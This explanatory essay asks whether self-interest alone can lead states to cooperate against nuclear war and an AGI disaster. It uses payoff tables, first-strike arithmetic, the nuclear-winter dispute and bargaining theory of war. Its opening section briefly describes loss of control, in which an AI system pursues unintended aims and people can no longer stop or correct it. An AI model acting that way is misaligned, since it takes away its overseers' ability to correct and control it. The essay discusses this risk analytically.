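# International Cooperation on Nuclear War and AGI: Is Self-Interest Enough?

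## Why can't one country avoid nuclear war or an AGI disaster on its own?

Nuclear war and the unsafe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) endanger even countries that have no part in causing them. A nuclear war is a war in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. AGI is AI that can do most economically and militarily important thinking tasks at least as well as people, and several companies are trying to build it. The AGI disaster that matters most here is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop or correct it.

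No government can remove either danger through its own restraint. It can resolve never to launch a nuclear weapon, but a rival may still launch one at it. Even a country that stays out of the war may be hit by fallout, or lose harvests if smoke from burning cities cools the climate. Similarly, a country that bans AGI at home is still exposed if a company abroad builds a system and loses control of it.

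Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint written mostly by philosophers, call loss of control over AI a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. They contrast it with "traditional threats like nuclear weapons". The difference is probably one of degree. A missile has a target, while a runaway AI system need not have one, but retaliation and smoke can also harm the country that starts a nuclear war.

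### Who has paired the two dangers

The best-known text to pair AI with nuclear war is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It calls for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, as did Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. No leader from Meta had signed when the Center issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

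The statement is one sentence long, so it contains little argument, and people could sign it for quite different reasons. The Center said the statement was partly meant to create common knowledge of how many people worried about the worst risks. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, went further in the press release, arguing that AI risk would need global action and that the world "has successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war". The claim about nuclear cooperation looks weaker in 2026, now that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired without a replacement.

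Nobel laureates have since linked nuclear war and AI more explicitly. In July 2025 about 20 of them met some 60 nuclear experts in Chicago and issued *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). A year later a successor meeting at the Vatican, whose title named both dangers, issued the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration. More than a dozen laureates signed it on 16 July (Diaz-Maurin, *AI for peace*, 2026). The declaration describes a worsening nuclear arms race and "an equally dangerous AI race". It calls on governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible through verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others keep their word.

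The nuclear and AI dangers in the Rome declaration partly overlap, and the laureates also want a treaty against the reckless use of AI inside nuclear command systems. The parallel between the nuclear and AI races is what bears on self-interest, and the declaration is rather gloomy about it. Its signatories think the concentration of advanced AI in a few countries and companies leaves "limited incentives for cooperation". They close by appealing to readers "as human beings to human beings", a phrase from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein.

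The newest major declaration, from November 2026, concerns AI alone. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose text the Dutch government published, the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks by itself. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

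### The claim, and three questions inside it

Some people argue that nuclear war and an AGI disaster are against the interests even of an actor who cares about nobody else, because the most callous ruler still has a life, a fortune and an office to lose. This argument is meant to persuade people who are unmoved by appeals to shared humanity. If it is right, states can cooperate without becoming kinder, as long as they see their own interests clearly.

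Whether it works depends on three questions that people often run together:

1. Is the disaster bad for the actor?
2. Is restraint (holding back when one could go ahead) the actor's best reply to what rivals do?
3. Does the person who decides bear the same gains and losses as everyone else?

The argument is persuasive mostly because it is easy to answer yes to the question about the disaster. But that answer doesn't settle the other two questions, as some simple arithmetic shows.

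A payoff is the value of an outcome to one player, counting gains and losses. Expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a country can start a risky project which brings it a gain of 20 if all goes well. If it goes badly, the disaster costs that country 200, and costs every other country 200 as well. The units are arbitrary. With a probability *p* of disaster, the expected value of the project to the country that starts it is

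(1 − *p*) × 20 − *p* × 200.

At a 10% risk this comes to 18 − 20 = −2, so a selfish country should leave the project alone. At a 5% risk it comes to 19 − 10 = 9, and a selfish country should go ahead, although the disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good. The break-even point is one chance in eleven, or about 9%. So "the disaster would be terrible for you" is never quite enough by itself. One also needs the probability and the size of the prize, and for nuclear war and AGI people disagree wildly about both. (One can also doubt whether averages are the right guide when the bad outcome is ruin and nobody gets a second try. A cautious government might refuse the 5% gamble too.)

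The calculation also gives doing nothing a value of 0, which is right only if nobody else has a project. If a rival goes ahead at a 10% risk of disaster, a country without a project has an expected loss of 20 and no prize to offset it.

### Three games with the same disaster

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, an outcome that would last once reached because no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, even though one friend will be a little disappointed, so the idea doesn't predict which shop they will choose.

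Now two countries, A and B, can each go ahead with the project. In the tables below, A picks the row, B picks the column, and A's payoff comes first. The prize stays at 20 and the disaster at 200, and if both go ahead without a disaster, each gets its own prize. The tables differ only in the risk when one country goes ahead and the risk when both do.

In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. This dilemma arises when the risk of disaster is 5% with one AGI project and 10% with two.

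| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A goes ahead** | 9, −10 | −2, −2 (stable) |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A gets −2 by going ahead too and −10 by holding back. A does better by going ahead in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B, so they end up with −2 each when they could have had 0. According to Roussel and colleagues, critics of a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) see the race to build it in much the same way, since a state that stops alone falls behind.

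In the **trust game**, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, but not otherwise. Here the risk is 10% with one project and 15% with two.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 (stable) | −20, −2 |
| **A goes ahead** | −2, −20 | −13, −13 (stable) |

Neither country wants to be the only one running the project, since even the winner expects to lose 2. But neither wants to hold back while the other runs it, so what A should do depends on how likely it thinks B is to go ahead. If A puts that chance at *q*, holding back is worth −20*q* and going ahead is worth −2 − 11*q*. Holding back is better only while *q* is below two in nine, or about 22%. So a country that sincerely prefers mutual restraint, and thinks its rival probably does too, will still go ahead if it sees a one-in-four chance that the rival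 will. Public signs of shared worry, like the 2023 statement, could matter a good deal in this game, though hardly at all in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some scholars whom Roussel and colleagues cite think the AI race is a trust game, and much of the dispute over the race is about which game it resembles.

In the game of **Chicken**, each player wants the other to back down, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. In a hypothetical AGI race, the risk of disaster might be 5% with one project and 20% with two.

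| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 (stable) |
| **A goes ahead** | 9, −10 (stable) | −24, −24 |

A's best reply is now the opposite of whatever B does. That gives each country a reason to look reckless so that the other gives way. If both do this and neither gives way, each gets −24. Mutual restraint isn't stable here either, because each country would abandon it for the payoff of 9. Writers on nuclear crises have long used Chicken as their model.

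In all three tables, each country loses 200 if the disaster happens, so a selfish country should always consider the disaster bad for itself. Both countries also prefer joint restraint to both going ahead. But joint restraint is stable only in the trust game, and even there, another outcome is also stable and is worse for both countries.

The tables cover only one round of play between two players who know the risks. They leave out outcomes in which players choose at random, and any power that the country holding back might lose to the country that goes ahead. If that loss lowered the expected payoff of the country holding back by a further 14 or more, the Chicken table would no longer be Chicken, and above 14 it would become a Prisoner's Dilemma.

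### More players, and who decides

When many countries are involved, the same problem leads them to spend too little on prevention. Preventing a shared disaster is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Suppose ten countries can each spend 3 on prevention, and each contribution is worth 1 to every one of the ten. If all pay, each gets 10 for its 3 and is 7 better off. If one country stops paying, it still gets 9 from the others' contributions and spends nothing, while the payers now net 6. If every country acts on this reasoning, nobody pays and nobody benefits. Economists call taking the benefit without paying free riding. Countries can do it without malice and without misjudging the danger. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, covers such cases, in which rational agents following their own interests produce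 a result that none of them wants. The exception is a country so large or so exposed that its own share of the benefit covers its cost, so it will pay even if nobody else does.

The argument so far treats a country as one person with one set of gains and losses. But the decision is made by a president, a ruling group or a company's chief executive, whose personal gains and losses can differ from the country's. The single project at a 10% risk had an expected value of −2 for the country. If the person in charge gains 20 from success but has only 50 to lose, perhaps because he is old, well protected or about to lose office anyway, his own expected value is 18 − 5 = 13. An entirely selfish leader who fully understands the danger would therefore go ahead.

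### Late 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that in January 2026 Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. Of these 12,187 warheads, about 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantling. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total is falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads; military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 in a year. Leadership in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, is harder to quantify. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose chief executives signed the 2023 statement,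 are still at the front, and all three are American or American-owned. China is the main challenger. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris declaration in November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway also signed it, but those of the United States and China did not, according to the list in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, in *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026).

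## Is starting a nuclear war a losing bet for the country that starts it?

A government that considers a nuclear first strike faces a sum like the one for the risky project, except that the disaster now depends on how many of the enemy's weapons the strike misses. Let *p* be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *V* the prize if it does, *I* the cost of the attack itself, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't. The attacker pays *I* either way, so attacking has an expected value of

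*pV* − *I* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

If peace is worth 0, the attack pays only when

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

Suppose an attacker values the prize at 100 (*V*), loses 10 by attacking (*I*) and would lose another 1,000 to retaliation (*D*). With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the attack is a terrible bet, because the prize would have to be worth more than 1,020 to justify it. To break even, the attacker needs a chance of success of (*I* + *D*)/(*V* + *D*), or about 92%. If the loss from retaliation were 10,000, the attacker would need about 99%.

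So a larger *D* deters more. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, treats this idea as central to mutual assured destruction but disputes that it applies to AGI. The idea holds for a first strike because the attacker can avoid the retaliation by not attacking, unless it expects the enemy to strike anyway, which makes crises dangerous.

The formula crudely counts any retaliation as the full *D*, whether one enemy warhead survives or a hundred. A government might care about the difference, but for most governments, losing even a few cities would outweigh anything they could win.

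### Why hidden warheads make success so unlikely

A country with second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose it hides 200 warheads, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^200, which is about 0.0035%, or one in 28,500. With the payoffs above, the prize would have to be worth almost 29 million, nearly 29,000 times the damage from retaliation, for the attacker to break even.

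That calculation assumes that each warhead survives or perishes independently of the others. If the same 200 warheads are on ten submarines, twenty on each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine, ten warheads still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is about 60%. Retaliation also needs somebody to order it, so an attack on commanders or communications could prevent the launch of many warheads at once. A small nuclear power with one submarine at sea and all its other weapons in known places is relying on that submarine staying hidden.

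*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press for Harvard's Belfer Center, lists the ways states protect their arsenals: hardening them, for example in reinforced silos, moving and concealing them, and building more weapons than they need. By the later Cold War both superpowers had done all of this on such a scale that neither could hope to disarm the other, even in a surprise attack, a condition known as mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for much of the 1960s, thought it was "not mad" but logical, according to Notre Dame News' *Study offers sobering analysis of US nuclear dominance*.

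Some analysts think deterrence needs much less. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a volume from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, includes the "optimistic" view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. The arithmetic supports this view as long as *D* is much larger than *V*. In the example, an attacker with a 90% chance of complete success still expects to lose 20.

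### What the attacker's own fires would do

A first strike might also ruin the attacker without any retaliation. Nuclear explosions over a city start fires that can merge into a firestorm, and the rising hot air carries up smoke containing soot, or black carbon. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but above about 12 kilometres there is little weather to remove it. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which heat the air around them and rise with it into the stratosphere. There they spread around the globe and block sunlight, causing the cooling known as nuclear winter. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) calculated that soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37% of its starting amount.

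The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the idea of nuclear winter in the 1980s, reasoned that the United States could win a nuclear war with little damage from retaliation and still have its survival threatened by smoke from burning Communist cities (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Robock and Toon (2012) argued in *Self-assured destruction* that a war between Russia and the United States could still cause a nuclear winter after the New START cuts, so an attack by either side "could be suicidal". Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, later told Kurtulik, in an article for the university, that a first strike would halt agriculture worldwide even if the other side did not retaliate.

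Call this harm *S*. The attacker suffers it whether or not the strike disarms the enemy, so the attack now pays only when

*V* > (*I* + *S* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

Even a strike that is certain to succeed (*p* = 1) benefits the attacker only if the prize exceeds *I* + *S*. In the example, a perfect strike is a loss if *S* is above 90. If that is right, better missiles or a better shield can't solve the attacker's problem, because the harm comes from its own weapons.

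How large might *S* be? In 2022 a team that included Robock and Toon ran climate, crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot, each matched to a possible war.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
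| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock. In every row, hunger kills several times as many people as the bombs do, and most of the people who starve live far from the fighting.

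A selfish attacker cares only about the harm to its own country, and the harm from soot varies widely between countries. With 27 million tonnes of soot, calories from crops and fish fall by 30% to 86% in China, Russia, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea. They fall by less than 10% in India, Pakistan and Israel, which are nearer the equator. So a war in South Asia could damage Russian harvests more than Indian ones. Soot alone would hardly deter India or Pakistan, though each has the other's retaliation to fear. The United States might also be able to feed itself after one of the smaller wars if it gave people the grain it now feeds to livestock.

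### The dispute over the soot

These estimates all depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, and scientists at the American weapons laboratories doubt that much of it would. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled the fireball, the fire and the climate in turn for a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred 15-kiloton weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they found that the fires would make about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but that the vast majority would stay below 12 kilometres and leave the air fairly quickly. The effects on global temperature were much smaller than in earlier work and lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

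When the same team placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at an altitude of about 9 to 13 kilometres, it got climate effects similar to those of earlier studies. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two groups' work and also attributes the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow a bomb on a crowded city. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a third group modelled individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a climate model. Its results fell between those of the other two, with global temperatures dropping by 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned and hardly at all if only suburbs did, as ZME Science reported.

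A US National Academies committee reviewed the question at Congress's request, but its June 2025 report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, didn't settle it. The committee did no modelling of its own and didn't connect particular wars to particular outcomes. It judged the climate models fairly sound but found that nobody knows enough about what would burn in a modern city, how the fire would spread, how high the smoke would rise and how fast rain would remove it. Uncertainty accumulates at each step from the explosion to food shortages.

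The committee also thought many older studies had modeled wars too large for today's arsenals. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, because it assumed a country would keep about half of its stockpile in reserve. The last row of the table has 4,400, all on cities. But the row with 500 warheads still leaves 2.5 billion people without food, so a smaller war would still be disastrous if the soot rises as Robock and Toon expect.

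Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly don't. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in keeping a first strike credible influences their findings. That is a reason to check the Los Alamos fire model independently, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong. The National Academies also found gaps in the fire science. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027.

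An attacker would have to decide before the science is settled, and even an uncertain risk of famine could change its decision. If it sees a 10% chance that the fires it starts would cause a famine that costs it 1,000, then *S* is 100, and even the perfect strike is a losing bet. At 5%, *S* is 50 and the perfect strike is a winning bet. The argument from soot is therefore much stronger than the word "unproven" suggests, but too weak to justify calling a first strike "suicidal".

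The nuclear winter argument also applies mainly to attacks that burn cities. A strike meant to disarm an enemy would aim at missile fields, bomber bases and submarine ports, and many of these have less around them to burn. Hawks noticed this early and, according to Rueter and Kalil in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, used the idea of nuclear winter to argue for limited strikes, "environmentally sensitive weapons" and missile defence, while doves used it to argue for arms control.

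### Could an attack ever pay?

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union around 1950, after it tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In a 1957 obituary for *Life* magazine, Clay Blair reported him as asking why, if one proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, one shouldn't do it today.

His reasoning makes some sense under the formula. Moscow had only a few bombs and no dependable way to drop them on America, so *D* was small but would grow every year. If the loss from retaliation is 50 rather than 1,000, the attacker in the example needs only a 40% chance of success. If waiting also carries an expected loss, peace is worth less than 0, and attacking looks better still.

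The formula needed a good value for *p*. American planners rejected preventive war in 1950, in the policy paper NSC-68, partly because they judged that a nuclear attack alone wouldn't make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Eurasia. An attack would have brought heavy losses and might well not have achieved its aim. The loss von Neumann feared from waiting also hasn't happened in the 76 years since, though luck may be part of the reason.

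The more serious modern case that a first strike could succeed rests on counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model to argue that the United States could conceivably disarm both Russia and China by striking first. According to their 2017 brief, improved accuracy raised an American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% in 2017. They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. Radar satellites, drones and ground sensors were also making mobile missiles easier to find.

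Suppose each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo, and warheads fail independently of one another. With two warheads on each of 200 silos, two silos survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is 13%. With three per silo, the chance is 82%. With four, which takes 800 warheads, it is 98%, and only this exceeds the 92% that the attacker needs in the example. So accuracy has changed the answer for an attack on silos alone, provided that the missiles are still in the silos when the warheads arrive.

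But silos are the easiest targets. *Open to question* (2006), from the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig's research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, replied to Lieber and Press that about half of Russia's land-based missiles would probably soon be on trucks, which would have a good chance of surviving if Russia operated them properly. Submarines are even harder to find. Snyder and Pelopidas's *New Era or New Error?* (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Lieber and Press accept that the strongest countries should be able to keep survivable forces, but they expect weaker ones to struggle.

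A first strike on Russia or the United States still seems to be a losing bet by a huge margin, but one on a country with a few dozen warheads might not be. Such a country can recognize this and build more. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China to go from roughly 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

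Better accuracy also weakens two other reasons not to launch a nuclear attack. Lieber and Press argue elsewhere that accurate nuclear strikes on weapons could create virtually no fallout, and so kill far fewer people. If the strikes also avoided cities, they would make less soot.

Missile defence affects *p* because it can stop warheads that survive a first strike. In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered a national missile shield, which he now calls Golden Dome. That May he promised that it would be fully operational before the end of his term, with a success rate close to 100%. In 2026 it is still in development. Suppose that a shield stops 90% of the warheads it faces, which would be remarkable against an enemy that uses decoys. If the enemy launches its 200 warheads first, about 20 get through. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys each warhead with 95% probability, only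 about one gets through on average. The chance that none gets through is 37%, compared with 0.0035% for the same first strike without a shield.

A 37% chance is still far below 92%, so the attack remains a bad bet. A shield that stops half the warheads gives a chance of less than 1%. But a shield is much more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits, and a rival may reasonably worry about that whatever the owner intends. The rival's cheapest response is to build more warheads. With 400 warheads instead of 200, the 37% chance drops to 13%.

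The remaining case is a nuclear attack that does not target the enemy's arsenal. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, cites strategic theorists who thought that limited nuclear war, with aims short of destroying the enemy's country or its nuclear forces, could be rational and even highly attractive in a major conflict. Weak states have the clearest reason to consider it. Lieber and Press note that many countries now rely on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces. An issue brief from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, finds that North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces and new tactical warhead are well suited to limited attack.

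Here *p* instead means the chance that the enemy backs down when it could retaliate, which nobody can calculate by counting warheads. The baseline is also different. Suppose a ruler is losing a conventional war and expects to lose 500 if defeated. A limited strike adds a loss of 10 whether or not it works. If it works, he keeps what he has. If it fails, the nuclear reply adds a loss of 1,000. The strike then needs only a 51% chance of success to break even, because he already expects to lose 500 without it. At 60%, his expected loss is 410 if he strikes and 500 if he holds back.

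The soot would do little to deter a leader considering a strike with a few small nuclear weapons on military targets, since they would produce very little of it. The chance that the war doesn't stay limited could deter him, but he can only guess how likely that is, because no country has ever used a nuclear weapon against an enemy that could retaliate with its own.

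## If nobody gains from nuclear war, how could one still happen?

The argument that war doesn't pay is older than nuclear weapons. Norman Angell, an English journalist, made it famous in a 1909 pamphlet, which he expanded a year later into *The Great Illusion*. His main claim was that in an economy that runs on credit and trade, a country can't enrich itself by conquering another. Germany had annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871, but the farms and factories there still belonged to private owners, so the ordinary German was no richer. If a German army looted the Bank of England, the collapse of credit would cost German business far more than the gold was worth.

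Angell thought war had become pointless, not impossible, as people often remember him saying. He worried that it would happen anyway as long as statesmen believed it was profitable. The First World War began in 1914, killed around nine million soldiers, brought down the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires, and left even the European victors deep in debt. The war largely supported Angell's economic argument, but it disproved a hope that many readers took from his book, that countries would stop fighting once war was no longer profitable.

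Perhaps the leaders of 1914 didn't believe him. Some historians think Germany's rulers wanted the war and expected to profit from it. But leaders can also see ruin coming and still fail to avoid it. That possibility matters more for nuclear war, because few leaders now doubt how destructive it would be.

### Why rational countries fight

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave political science its standard account of how a war can happen even if nobody gains from it. In his example, two countries are bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 on average to each country, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because avoiding war saves $40 that the countries can share.

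More generally, suppose country A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A a share *a* of what is at stake and B a share *b*. Both prefer peace as long as A's part of the settlement lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Higher costs widen this range. There should therefore be a settlement that both sides prefer to war, so explaining a war requires explaining why they don't reach one. It isn't enough to say that a country fights because it expects to gain more than it loses.

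One explanation is that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have good reasons to lie about them. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". He expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight, so he learned almost nothing from the warning. Mobilising troops is more convincing, because a state that was bluffing would be less willing to do it, but it can bring the war closer. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without revealing how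 it planned to fight.

Countries may also see a bargain that suits them both but not trust each other to keep it, because no court or police force can enforce it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't solve the problem, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate later. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. After the $20 cost of fighting, attacking first is worth $55 to each country, and no split of $100 can give both that much. If the attacker wins only 65% of the time, attacking first is worth $45, and any split that gives each country at least that much will hold.

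A rising power causes a similar problem. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 100 a year, or 1,000 in total after discounting the future. The rising country has a 30% chance of winning a war over it this year and a 70% chance from next year on. War would do its rival damage worth 200. If the rival attacks now, it can expect 700 − 200 = 500. If it waits, it can get at most the full 100 this year, and then terms from a stronger neighbour worth only 100 in total (300 − 200). Together these are worth about 190 today. The rising country would gladly promise to stay moderate, but the rival has no reason to believe it. Von Neumann argued for bombing the Soviet Union around 1950 on much the same logic. But even in this case, the rival does better to wait if war would do it damage worth more than 600.

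Fearon also accepts that some things can't be divided, such as a throne, though he finds this the least convincing reason for war. Countries can usually get around the problem by paying each other or linking one dispute to another, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another commitment problem, because two countries could draw lots instead of fighting, but the loser might not honour the result. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance.

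Nuclear weapons change the numbers in all of this. If both countries can retaliate after any attack, the cost of war is many times the value of anything they might be arguing about, and both would prefer any division of the stakes to fighting. By Fearon's logic, rational countries in this position should never fight a nuclear war on purpose. (Two countries that could each disarm the other would be back with the gunslingers.)

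### Risking a war without choosing one

If giving way is always better than fighting a nuclear war, a threat to start one isn't believable, and a rival can keep making small gains. The American economist Thomas Schelling described a way around this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A country can take a step, such as a blockade or a military alert, that might escalate into a nuclear war that neither side chose. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", also known as brinkmanship.

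Nuclear war could happen even if both sides are rational and want to avoid it. Suppose a country would lose 50 points by giving way in a crisis and 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below 5%. If its rival would lose 100 by giving way and the same 1,000 in a war, the rival should stand firm up to 10%. The rival can therefore win by raising the risk to 6% or 7%, without deciding to fight. But neither side knows the other's limit, and each gains by pretending that its own is higher, so the risk may go well beyond what either intended. Even if it doesn't, ten crises that each reach a 5% risk have about a 40% chance of producing at least one war.

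Schelling also worried about fear that reinforces itself. A householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to. He might think so only because he believes the other has the same fear of him. Schelling called the version between countries the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

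The danger depends on how much a country could reduce its losses by striking first. Suppose a country loses 1,000 units if it is struck first. If it would still lose 900 by striking first, because the enemy's hidden weapons survive, striking makes sense only for a leader who is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If striking first cuts the loss to 200, a leader needs to be only 20% sure. A leader who knows that the enemy's threshold is also 20% has more reason to fear an attack.

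Fearon doubts that two governments would have much trouble talking their way out of this spiral if mutual fear were the only problem. He cites an earlier argument by Powell that rational adversaries wouldn't fall into it at all. This seems mostly right for calm times, since a frightened leader can offer concessions, which are better than any nuclear war. The spiral probably needs something to start it, such as an alarm.

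Weapons bought for protection can make the fear worse. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" for the way a country's efforts to make itself safer often make others less safe, even if it has no wish to attack. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the problem is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Missiles in submarines were fairly reassuring by this standard because they could retaliate but were, at the time, too inaccurate to destroy silos. Accurate missiles and shields are more alarming because they favour whoever strikes first. Fearon objects that the dilemma doesn't explain war by itself, because two insecure countries could still bargain. But it helps explain why they might build arsenals that bring the 90% in the example down towards 20%.

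### The night of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were worse than they had been in years.

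Petrov had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real American first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

It is hard to say how close this came to war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the generals above him might also have waited for the radar. But his reasoning would be less reliable in a crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system produces a false alarm one night in a thousand. In a calm period, the chance of a real attack each night might be one in 100,000, so an alarm is about 99% likely to be false. In a severe crisis, that chance might be one in 100, and the same alarm is 91% likely to be real. Even a leader who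 wouldn't strike without being 90% sure would then strike, despite a 9% chance that the alarm was false.

False alarms are most dangerous during the crises that brinkmanship creates. A country with well-hidden weapons has the safer option of waiting to see whether anything explodes, because it can still retaliate afterwards. But a leader who relies on missiles in silos has to decide whether to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive.

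### What 2% a year adds up to

The chance of nuclear war in any one year may be small, but it accumulates. If it is 2% every year, the chance of at least one war is about 18% over ten years (1 − 0.98^10) and about 64% over fifty (1 − 0.98^50). In the table below, the half-life is the time it takes for the chance of a war to reach 50%. The last column is the chance that the world would have avoided nuclear war from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to 2026.

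| Risk per year | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years | Half-life (years) | Average wait (years) | Chance of no war, 1949–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 693 | 1,000 | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 69 | 100 | 46% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 34 | 50 | 21% |
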